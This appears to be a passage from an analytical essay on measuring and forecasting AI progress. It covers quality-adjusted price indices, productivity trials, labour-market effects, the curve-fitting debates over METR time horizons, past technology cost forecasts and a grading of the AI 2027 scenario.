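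*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the two methods using 21,024 list prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year, while the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (95% interval, 10% to 59%). The average listed price rose slightly, so the whole hedonic decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

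The hedonic index needs a capability scale with meaningful intervals, which raises the same problem as the ECI. Two scales can rank models almost identically and still give considerably different estimates of how fast prices are falling. Zhu built a scale from benchmark scores, then rebuilt it without six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have trained on their questions. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two scales. But when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the estimated annual price decline shrank from 59% to 32%. In the paper's main analysis, which allows for errors in the capability estimates, the change was smaller and could have been zero.

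The price per completed task is even less certain. Zhu estimates that it rose 36% a year from April 2025, rose 120% from September 2025, or fell 38% from March 2026, depending on the starting month and how the index is built. All three estimates end in July 2026, and each has an uncertainty interval that includes both a rise and a fall. The November revision of the paper withdraws an earlier result about tasks.

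The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, counted tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, whose work Zhu discusses, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu can't test that estimate because the task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

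The choice of index also affects measured output and productivity, because economists calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If spending on AI services doubles in a year, real output rises 2.2-fold if the price index falls by 7% and 3.3-fold if it falls by 40%.

### From faster work to finished products

Randomised trials directly measure how much time AI saves. In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They were working on large projects they knew well, where AI may have been little help.

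METR began a larger trial in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, but METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial to avoid doing them without AI.

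Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and doesn't affect the others, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, AI saves only 14% of the time on the remaining seven. Better tools can make such a trial less reliable, because more people refuse to go without them.

Even a correct estimate of time saved doesn't show how much output increases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with software releases and downloads, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

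Testing, review and decisions about what to build may now be the main constraint. Developers may also be releasing programs that few people want, or adding features that improve each release without making releases more frequent. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, because they miss software that companies write for their own use, and because a better program may not gain users immediately. But using coding activity to measure economic impact would have overstated the rise in releases about sixfold.

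### Work that experienced workers accept

Software is a small part of the economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on a much wider range of jobs. They took 6,648 tasks that involve text from a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and wrote up to two concrete examples of each. People with experience of the work then rated answers from 41 models on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view each answer. They gave more than 60,000 ratings in all.

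The workers rated 60% of the answers 7 or higher, meaning a manager could use them without edits. They rated 50% as at least as good as an average worker's and 27% as better. The share of usable answers ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study tested only tasks with some text.

Mertens and colleagues found that the time a task takes people only weakly predicted success. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, compared with 1.08 when they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data. If the success rate starts at 60%, a tenfold increase in length lowers it to 53% with the first slope and 34% with the second. They found no statistically significant relation in about half of the job families.

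Mertens and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the difference is that METR's tasks are more alike and have more definite answers. Errors in the workers' time estimates could also flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

The flatter the curve of success against task length, the faster a given improvement in success raises the time horizon. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, an increase in log-odds of about 0.36 a year. On the flat curve, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.08, so the horizon doubles every 2.7 months. On the steeper curve, each doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.33, so the same improvement would double the horizon only every 11 months.

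Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate. The corresponding failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. A reader who saw only the 2.7-month doubling time would expect a much more sudden change in the labour market than one who saw the failure rate.

These results describe what models can do with a well-prepared request. GPT-4 had selected tasks on which it estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. Each prompt contained all the information needed, so the models did not have to find files, use other software or ask colleagues. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The models included the two that top its capabilities index, and they were much newer than any model Mertens and colleagues tested.

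### Young workers

If AI can do a large share of office tasks, employers may need fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this effect in payroll records covering millions of US workers in their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment across age groups. In August 2026, they reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

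The 19% gap compares employment among exposed workers with employment among their peers, so it doesn't show how many jobs were lost. A gap of that size means that exposed employment fell by 11% if peer employment grew by 10%, but hardly changed if peer employment grew by 23%.

The main rival explanation is that hiring slowed for other reasons. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, after technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic. When a company cuts back, it often stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, which hurts beginners most. Software development is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, so a slump in technology hiring would look much like its effect.

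Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm, and repeated the analysis without technology companies. The gap between the two groups remained in both cases, which is good evidence against a simple industry slump. But a firm short of money might still cancel new software projects while keeping its customer-service staff, which would also open a gap within the firm.

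A gap caused by interest rates should shrink when borrowing gets cheaper and hiring recovers, whereas one caused by AI should widen as firms use AI more. Data on which firms had bought AI tools would also help distinguish the two explanations, because a gap caused by AI should open first at those firms.

### Money as the vertical axis

Someone who distrusts the other axes may still prefer to measure progress in money. Money has a standard unit and a true zero, and most people already know why it matters. A forecaster who predicts that unemployment will double doesn't have to explain why anyone should care, as they would if they predicted that an index will reach 200. Spending also reflects the judgment of people with something to lose. A firm that pays ten times as much for a new model presumably expects it to be worth the price, whatever its benchmark scores.

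Revenue shows only that customers will buy at the current price, which investors may be subsidizing. If a developer spends $2 to serve every $1 of sales, its revenue could keep doubling until investors stop covering the difference. Some customers also buy because they expect benefits they have not yet seen. And if a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the charts show $10 billion of investment and $10 billion of revenue, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything.

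Revenue can fall while use rises. If the price of a task falls by 90% and people buy five times as many, revenue halves. Revenue can also exaggerate small differences between models, since customers who can switch easily may all choose the slightly better one.

Effects on output and employment are better measures of impact than revenue because they don't depend on who pays for the AI. But they lag behind capability. Firms have to find uses for a model, connect it to their records, train staff and reorganise work, and they may do all this with a model that was already good enough a year earlier. So weak productivity figures are poor evidence that today's models are weak, and productivity may rise suddenly long after the improvement that made the rise possible.

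I think money is the best axis for forecasts about money, because it measures the outcome directly. For capability, it is another proxy, and it doesn't reliably rank models, since a better model can earn less than a cheaper or better-marketed one. Adjusting prices for quality does not solve this because, as Zhu's results show, the adjustment depends on how far apart the capability scale places the models.

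## Telling an exponential from other curves

A forecaster who accepts METR's time horizon as the right vertical axis still has to decide what kind of curve the points lie on. An exponential, a curve about to level off and a curve about to shoot upward can all pass close to the points for the same dozen models, yet one may reach month-long tasks next year and another may never reach them.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

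The logistic curve *y* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))) reaches half its ceiling *L* at date *m*, its inflection point, where it stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Long before then it nearly matches the exponential *L*·e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)). Dividing one by the other shows how nearly:

logistic ÷ exponential = 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*t* − *m*))) = 1 − *y*/*L*

The ratio is one minus the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached.

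| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential is too high by a factor of | Distance from the inflection point, in early doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 4.2 before |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.2 before |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.6 before |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.6 after |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 after |

METR (2026) puts the usual error on a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. An exponential and a logistic with the same early growth differ by less than that until the logistic reaches half its ceiling, so a single model's horizon could fit either curve until then. If the horizon doubles every four months at first, the logistic takes 17 months to climb from 5% of its ceiling to half, and the exponential appears to fit throughout that time.

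Early data are even less useful for estimating the height of the ceiling. Two logistic curves can start along the same exponential when one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 1,000. When the exponential reaches five hours, the two curves are less than 5% apart.

Forecasters can detect a slowdown earlier from a curve's slope than from its height. A logistic curve's relative growth rate is *k*(1 − *y*/*L*), so its doubling time is twice as long at half the ceiling as it was at the start. Since comparisons between models are more precise than estimates of a single model's horizon, a slowdown of that size should show up once several models have come out near the inflection point. But a forecaster who refits the exponential after every release will get a slightly shallower line each time, which hides part of the gap between the exponential and the data.

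Benchmark percentages are an easier case because their ceiling is known. In *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blogger criticises exponential curves that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick drew through scores on four benchmarks. One curve stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 with a doubling time of 237 days, so it would have passed 100% in under seven weeks. The blogger also points out that scores should scatter on both sides of a well-fitted curve, but on one of Mollick's charts the latest eight models all fell below it.

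The 100% mark is a limit of the test, so the blogger goes too far in concluding that AI itself is improving along a logistic curve. A time horizon has no such maximum, although METR can't measure far beyond its longest tasks.

### Linear, hyperbolic or exponential

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of METR's first paper on time horizons, fitted three curves to the horizons of 12 leading models released since 2019. A straight line fitted poorly, as did a hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. An exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (*R*² ≥ 0.96).

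Linear growth is easy to rule out. A straight line from GPT-2's time horizon of two seconds in February 2019 to o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 passes through 73 minutes in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with a horizon of about five minutes.

A high *R*² is weak evidence against curves that bend moderately. If a horizon's growth rate rises steadily to three times its initial value over six years, a straight line through the logarithms still has an *R*² of 0.98, assuming no measurement error. A high *R*² doesn't exclude a ceiling either. If models' horizons are spread evenly on a log scale between two seconds and 110 minutes, an *R*² of 0.96 means they typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of 1.6. An exponential that matches a logistic curve's early growth differs from it by that much when the logistic has reached 38% of its ceiling.

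Kwa and colleagues chose not to fit a logistic curve or a double exponential because they thought that, with only 12 models, the extra parameters would fit noise more than improve the forecast. Because the trend showed no signs of levelling off, they considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". This is a good reason not to publish an estimate of where the trend will level off, but it is not evidence that the trend will continue indefinitely.

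### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which they call a sigmoid, to 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. They say METR had dismissed a plateau because METR's own sigmoid put the inflection point far in the future, but the version of METR's paper that includes o3 gives no such date.

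They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, a horizon is the product of two technologies:

horizon = *γ*₁ · base · (1 + *γ*₂ · reasoning)

The base term represents what a model can do without reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason. Each term follows its own curve over time. If both curves are logistic, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning models arrived just as progress in base ability was slowing, and the two curves combined looked like one long exponential.

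| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

These errors are measured in minutes, not logarithms, so the newest models dominate the total. A curve that overestimates GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of ten is off by 0.3 minutes, which adds 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that is 10% off for a model with a 160-minute horizon is off by 16 minutes, which adds 256, nearly 3,000 times as much. METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so logarithms are the fairer choice, and they make the tenfold error on GPT-2 by far the larger of the two.

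The last row of the table shows that the ranking depends on more than the shapes of the curves. If *γ*₂ is close to zero, the version with two exponentials turns into METR's plain exponential, so at its best it can't fit worse than METR's. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' results on individual tasks, while the table measures its error on horizons. They acknowledge that differences in fitting make the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, which favours curves with more parameters. METR's line has two parameters, the single logistic three and the product model six.

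Later models are a better test of the logistic fit, which has its inflection in June 2025. A logistic curve is symmetric, so its values at equal times before and after the inflection add up to the ceiling. METR estimated a horizon of 39 minutes for o1, released six months before the inflection, and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five and a half months after it. These add up to 212 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must be roughly three and a half hours.

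METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, was 12 hours. Even the lower end of its confidence interval, five hours, is above that ceiling. Scott Alexander uses the episode as his prime example of people announcing a plateau at the moment they happen to be looking, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten.

The model with two technologies is harder to rule out because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then levels off. AI models released that spring therefore could not show which forecast was better. If both curves pass near GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and double about every seven months, they reach a time horizon of about six hours by July. The headline estimate for Opus 4.6 was already twice that in February, so the long-run exponential was too low as well.

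Ge and colleagues say they want "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They showed that a curve with a very different forecast can be drawn through METR's points. The conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which is a stronger claim than their fits support.

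### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted the same kind of item response model to METR's task results with four different shapes for how AI ability rises over time. The model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an AI's ability corresponds to the logarithm of its horizon. The table gives the average predicted date for each threshold, with 95% intervals.

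| Path of ability | What the horizon does | Reaches one month of work | Reaches 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | grows exponentially | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | can grow faster or slower than exponentially | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | grows superexponentially | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
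| Saturating | levels off | almost never | almost never |

The four curves fit about equally well, judged by how well each should predict results left out of the fit. The three rising curves give dates for month-long tasks that differ by ten months. Their dates for tasks that take 125 years of work, a threshold some forecasters use for fully automated coding, differ by more than two and a half years. The fourth curve almost never reaches either task length.

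Moss found no support for slower-than-exponential growth when modelling ability as a power law. But the saturating curve, which slows down a great deal, fits just as well, so even the finding that growth isn't slowing depends on which curves the analyst allows. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on some date, but the data hardly changed the estimate of that date from the starting assumption. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact.

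Moss used the same model to claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Suppose an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. If half the tasks of that length are harder than average by 3 in log-odds and half are easier by 3, the AI succeeds on 17% of the hard ones and 99% of the easy ones, or 58% overall. Its overall success rate reaches 80% only on shorter tasks. At 50%, the gains on easier tasks cancel the losses on harder ones, so the 50% horizon doesn't change.

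For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes. METR staff replied that their method already comes close to the second definition because it fits one curve to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard. Moss conceded having wrongly described METR's method as using average tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were too short because they mix measured human times with much noisier estimates. These objections make the tenfold claim doubtful.

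It also matters less for forecasts than it seems to. Switching from average tasks to random ones delays the date when the 80% horizon reaches one month. The delay is 11 months on the quadratic curve and 20 months on the exponential. It is shorter on the quadratic because the horizon doubles faster on that curve.

### Where the trend starts

A forecaster who settles on an exponential still has to choose which models to include. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates. The longest horizon in that table is Claude Opus 4.5's, at 5 hours 20 minutes, and the last column shows how long it would take to reach 167 hours, a working month.

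| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 1.2 years |

The choice of curve affects forecasts more than most measurement errors do. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, starting from o1's 39-minute horizon, halving the horizon would delay reaching one month by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. METR's later fits changed little. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists their doubling times as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

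Part of the difference between the rows comes from a period of slow growth. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had one of five or six minutes in May 2024, less than one doubling in 14 months. The horizon doubled nearly six times in the next year and a half. A line that starts in 2023 averages the slow and fast periods, so it is less steep than one that starts in 2024, at the end of the slow period.

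The choice of tasks also affects the curve. When METR changed its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the AI models had not changed.

Choosing the break after looking at the chart makes a false alarm more likely, because forecasters pick the date where the slope changes most. Suppose a forecaster tests ten possible dates on a series with no real break, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The false accelerations that Ho and colleagues found in artificial data show how serious this problem can be.

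A forecaster who has an independent reason for the date has a stronger case. September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, is a natural choice because developers began to train models differently around then. The faster trend has also held up since METR first suggested it. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in it because it rested on seven models. But the horizon rose from o3's two hours in April 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. That is one doubling about every 115 days, much closer to the faster trend's 89 days than to the 2019 slope's 196. This isn't a clean test, because the lengths of most of the longest tasks are estimates, but a forecaster who kept the 2019 slope would have to explain why growth should return to it.

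### Doublings that keep getting shorter

A trend can also accelerate smoothly, without a break. The forecasting model behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

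The main argument for such a curve, which Kwa and colleagues also make, is that an AI able to do every task human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 80%, would have an infinite 80% horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The scenario also argues that long tasks may differ less in the skills they need. An AI that can handle a one-year project may need to learn little more to handle a two-year one.

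In a long critique published in 2025, the blogger titotal objected that the date of the explosion depends almost entirely on the assumed shrinkage in doubling times and hardly at all on how good today's models are. The arithmetic supports this. If the first doubling takes four months, a model with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes reaches one month of work after 16 months. A model with a horizon of one second, far worse than GPT-2, gets there after 35 months. On an ordinary exponential, where every doubling takes four months, the waits are 20 and 77 months. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly. The scenario's forecasters accepted some of the criticism and revised their model, but they kept superexponential growth as a serious possibility.

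The argument about the end point is valid if someone builds such a system, but it doesn't show when the bend begins. The horizon could double every six months for another decade and only then shoot up. Moss's result for the curve with an infinite end point suggests that we can't work out the date from METR's data.

Whether the curve fits the past depends on small details. We can draw an exponential and a curve with 10% shrinkage through the same two end points, GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compare where GPT-4 falls on each.

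| | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter | METR's estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task set | 7.9 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) |
| New task set | 8.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |

On the old tasks, only the exponential falls inside METR's confidence interval, and on the new tasks only the superexponential does. The end points are uncertain too, so this isn't a proper test of either curve. But anyone who claims that past time horizons rule out either curve should say which tasks they used.

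### What could drive the curve

The data points fit more than one curve, so the case for any one curve has to rest partly on what produces the growth. Alexander compares AI with an epidemic. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can predict the plateau while cases are still growing exponentially.

For people who have no such knowledge of AI, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In its simplest form, a trend that is *a* years old has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *x*) of surviving another *x* years. If the AI trend is seven years old, it has a 22% chance of ending within two years. The result is as sensitive to the choice of starting date as the doubling time is. If the current trend began with the reasoning models of 2024, it is two years old and the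 chance is 50%.

The most concrete reason to expect a slowdown is that developers can't keep multiplying their inputs. Kwa and colleagues note that training compute for the most impressive models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and doubt that it can grow by many more orders of magnitude within five years. They expect better algorithms to partly compensate. They also suggest that training models to act as agents may have given a one-time boost. Spending on such training can grow faster than the rest of the budget only while it is small. If it starts at 1% of the budget, two tenfold increases make it as large as the whole original budget.

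Ge and colleagues generalise this idea. If progress is a product of technologies that each follow an S-curve, it continues only as long as new ones arrive. The airspeed record, another of Alexander's examples, rose with propellers, turbojets and ramjets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Their supporting theorem covers a simplified version with evenly spaced S-curves, in which growth is fastest at the start and slows as each technology matures. But the growth of time horizons has sped up since 2024. The fitted version allows for this by letting reasoning start late, but then it needs a new technology to explain each acceleration, and it can't predict when the next technology will arrive.

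However, AI may speed up its own development. Kwa and colleagues thought it likely that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. If better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models sooner, the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence for this, though very uncertain. But if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last, the feedback is too weak to produce superexponential growth.

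Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that each model has a constant error rate, *λ*, per hour of human work, which makes its 50% horizon (ln 2)/*λ*. The fit to METR's data is loose, but under this formula the horizon can follow any of the three shapes, and a forecaster would need to know how *λ* falls from one model to the next to tell which. If *λ* starts at 16% an hour, for example, the horizon starts at about 4.3 hours.

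| Year | *λ* halves every year | *λ* falls by 4 percentage points every year | *λ* halves its distance to a floor of 2% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 1 | 8.7 hours | 5.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 2 | 17 hours | 8.7 hours | 13 hours |
| 3 | 35 hours | 17 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 | 69 hours | infinite | 24 hours |

The first column is an exponential, the second is a hyperbolic curve, and the third is exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 35 hours. Which curve the horizon follows then depends on what happens to the agents' failures. If better training removes a constant share of them each year, the horizon grows exponentially. If agents learn to notice and repair every kind of mistake, the horizon goes to infinity. If some failures have causes that no improvement in the model can remove, such as instructions that leave out something essential, the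 horizon levels off.

Researchers can look for such causes by reading the transcripts of failed runs. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and 2 of o1's. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks. Counting failures this way for each new model, with larger samples and a fixed set of tasks, would show which kinds are becoming less common and whether any has stopped declining.

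## How earlier extrapolations turned out

When several curves fit the same points, the record of past forecasts can also help choose between them. A tester picks a date in the past, hides all later data, extends the trend by a fixed rule and compares the result with what happened. Repeating this for many dates and series shows how large the errors usually are.

A forecast's error means little until we compare it with the error of a simpler rule, such as assuming that growth continues at the same rate. Suppose the longest time horizon is one hour and has been doubling every six months. A forecaster predicts five hours in a year's time, and the true figure turns out to be six, which makes the forecast too low by a factor of 1.2. The simpler rule would have predicted four hours and been too low by a factor of 1.5, so the forecaster did better. A forecast of three hours would have been too low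 by a factor of 2, which is worse than the simpler rule.

### What cost curves show

The best evidence on trend forecasts comes from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple rule on the costs of 53 of them. The rule starts from the latest cost, not from a line fitted through all the points, and assumes that the average rate of change so far will continue. In logarithms, each year's cost is

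*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + noise

where *μ* is the average yearly change. The noise has a standard deviation *K*, and each year's shock stays in the series for good. If the forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the variance of the error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. They are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and the second term is larger for longer forecasts. The table gives the typical error for a technology whose cost has yearly shocks of about 10%.

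| Years ahead | Slope estimated from 5 years | Slope estimated from 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.12 | factor of 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

Farmer and Lafond could match the errors they found only by assuming that successive changes in cost tend to resemble each other. This assumption makes long forecasts less certain than the table suggests. With it, the errors for very different technologies followed one common distribution, so they could attach probabilities to a forecast. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980, they gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

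Nagy and colleagues had tested several rules on nearly the same data in 2013. Two of them performed almost equally well: the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. According to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost grew steadily, by about 2.5% a year. If the error starts near zero, doubling the length of a forecast therefore quadruples this error.

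Agreement between the two laws is only weak evidence that a forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is too high or too low, the other's usually misses in the same direction by a similar amount. The errors also don't always cancel out across technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a study of six energy technologies in which every method, including asking experts, tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

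Some technologies have no downward cost trend to extrapolate. The price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive. Expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, so expert judgment is not always more accurate than extending a trend line.

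AI forecasters can borrow the method more safely than the error rates. Farmer and Lafond chose unit cost because they had data for it and could compare it across technologies. Cost in dollars per watt has a true zero, and a watt in 1980 is the same as a watt in 2013. Time horizons are measured in hours, but on a set of tasks that METR has replaced twice. The AI series are also short. Many of the cost series had only 15 or 20 points, so Farmer and Lafond pooled all 53, but AI does not have that many comparable series.

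### METR's 2025 trend

METR's March 2025 paper gave two doubling times, about seven months since 2019 and about four months since 2024. We can test both by extrapolating from the paper's best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes.

| Model | Released | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
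| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 7.1 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.7 hours | 10 hours | at least 16 hours |

The seven-month trend was too low every time, by a factor of four in February 2026. On that trend, models would have reached 12 hours in spring 2027, about 14 months later than they did. The four-month trend was nearly exact in 2025 but too low after that. The accuracy of a forecast that assumed no change in the rate therefore depended on how far back the forecaster measured the rate.

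METR estimated the last two rows on its enlarged task set. It also re-estimated 14 of its 33 earlier models on that set, and most of the results fell within the old confidence intervals. Among the models mentioned earlier, GPT-5's estimate rose the most, by 55%. If the enlarged set had raised Opus 4.6's horizon by as much, its horizon on the old set would be 7.7 hours, still more than twice the seven-month forecast. Measurement noise can't explain the gap either, since the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, above the seven-month forecast. But the interval for Opus 4.5 included both forecasts, so the data could not have distinguished between them before 2026.

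At the end of 2025, the seven-month trend looked too high on the 80% success rate version of METR's chart, even though it looked too low on the other version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and the trend predicted 37 minutes by the time Opus 4.5 came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figure as 27 minutes. The 80% horizon then jumped past the trend, to a little over an hour for Opus 4.6 and about four hours for Mythos Preview, against forecasts of 46 and 57 minutes.

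Even a well-informed forecaster can aim too low. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and set her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. By early March, she judged her forecast much too conservative.

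Doubling every four months from Opus 4.5's five hours would have given nearly 50 hours by the end of the year, above her 80th percentile. She had shifted her forecast slightly from the old rate towards the new one, which proved closer to what followed. Kinniment and colleagues estimated the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, though on another new set of tasks.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario gave dates and numbers for many different things, including benchmark scores and time horizons. When the group graded the scenario, it concluded that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as forecast, and it later revised its estimate to "more like 75%".

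Such a percentage uses time as the common unit across measures. For each measure, the grader divides the time the scenario allowed for reaching a given value by the time it actually took. If the scenario allowed six months and it actually took eight, the pace was 75%. The ratio does not depend on how the scale is spaced, as with comparing the time two companies take to climb between the same two levels.

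The forecast gives only a few dated values, so the grader has to interpolate between them. According to a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on LessWrong, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% when the scenario came out. The scenario forecast 85% by the end of August, and the best models reached 75%. Progress was 52% of the forecast pace if the interpolation is linear in the score, and 45% if it is linear in log-odds. Faulty tasks in the benchmark may have contributed to the shortfall.

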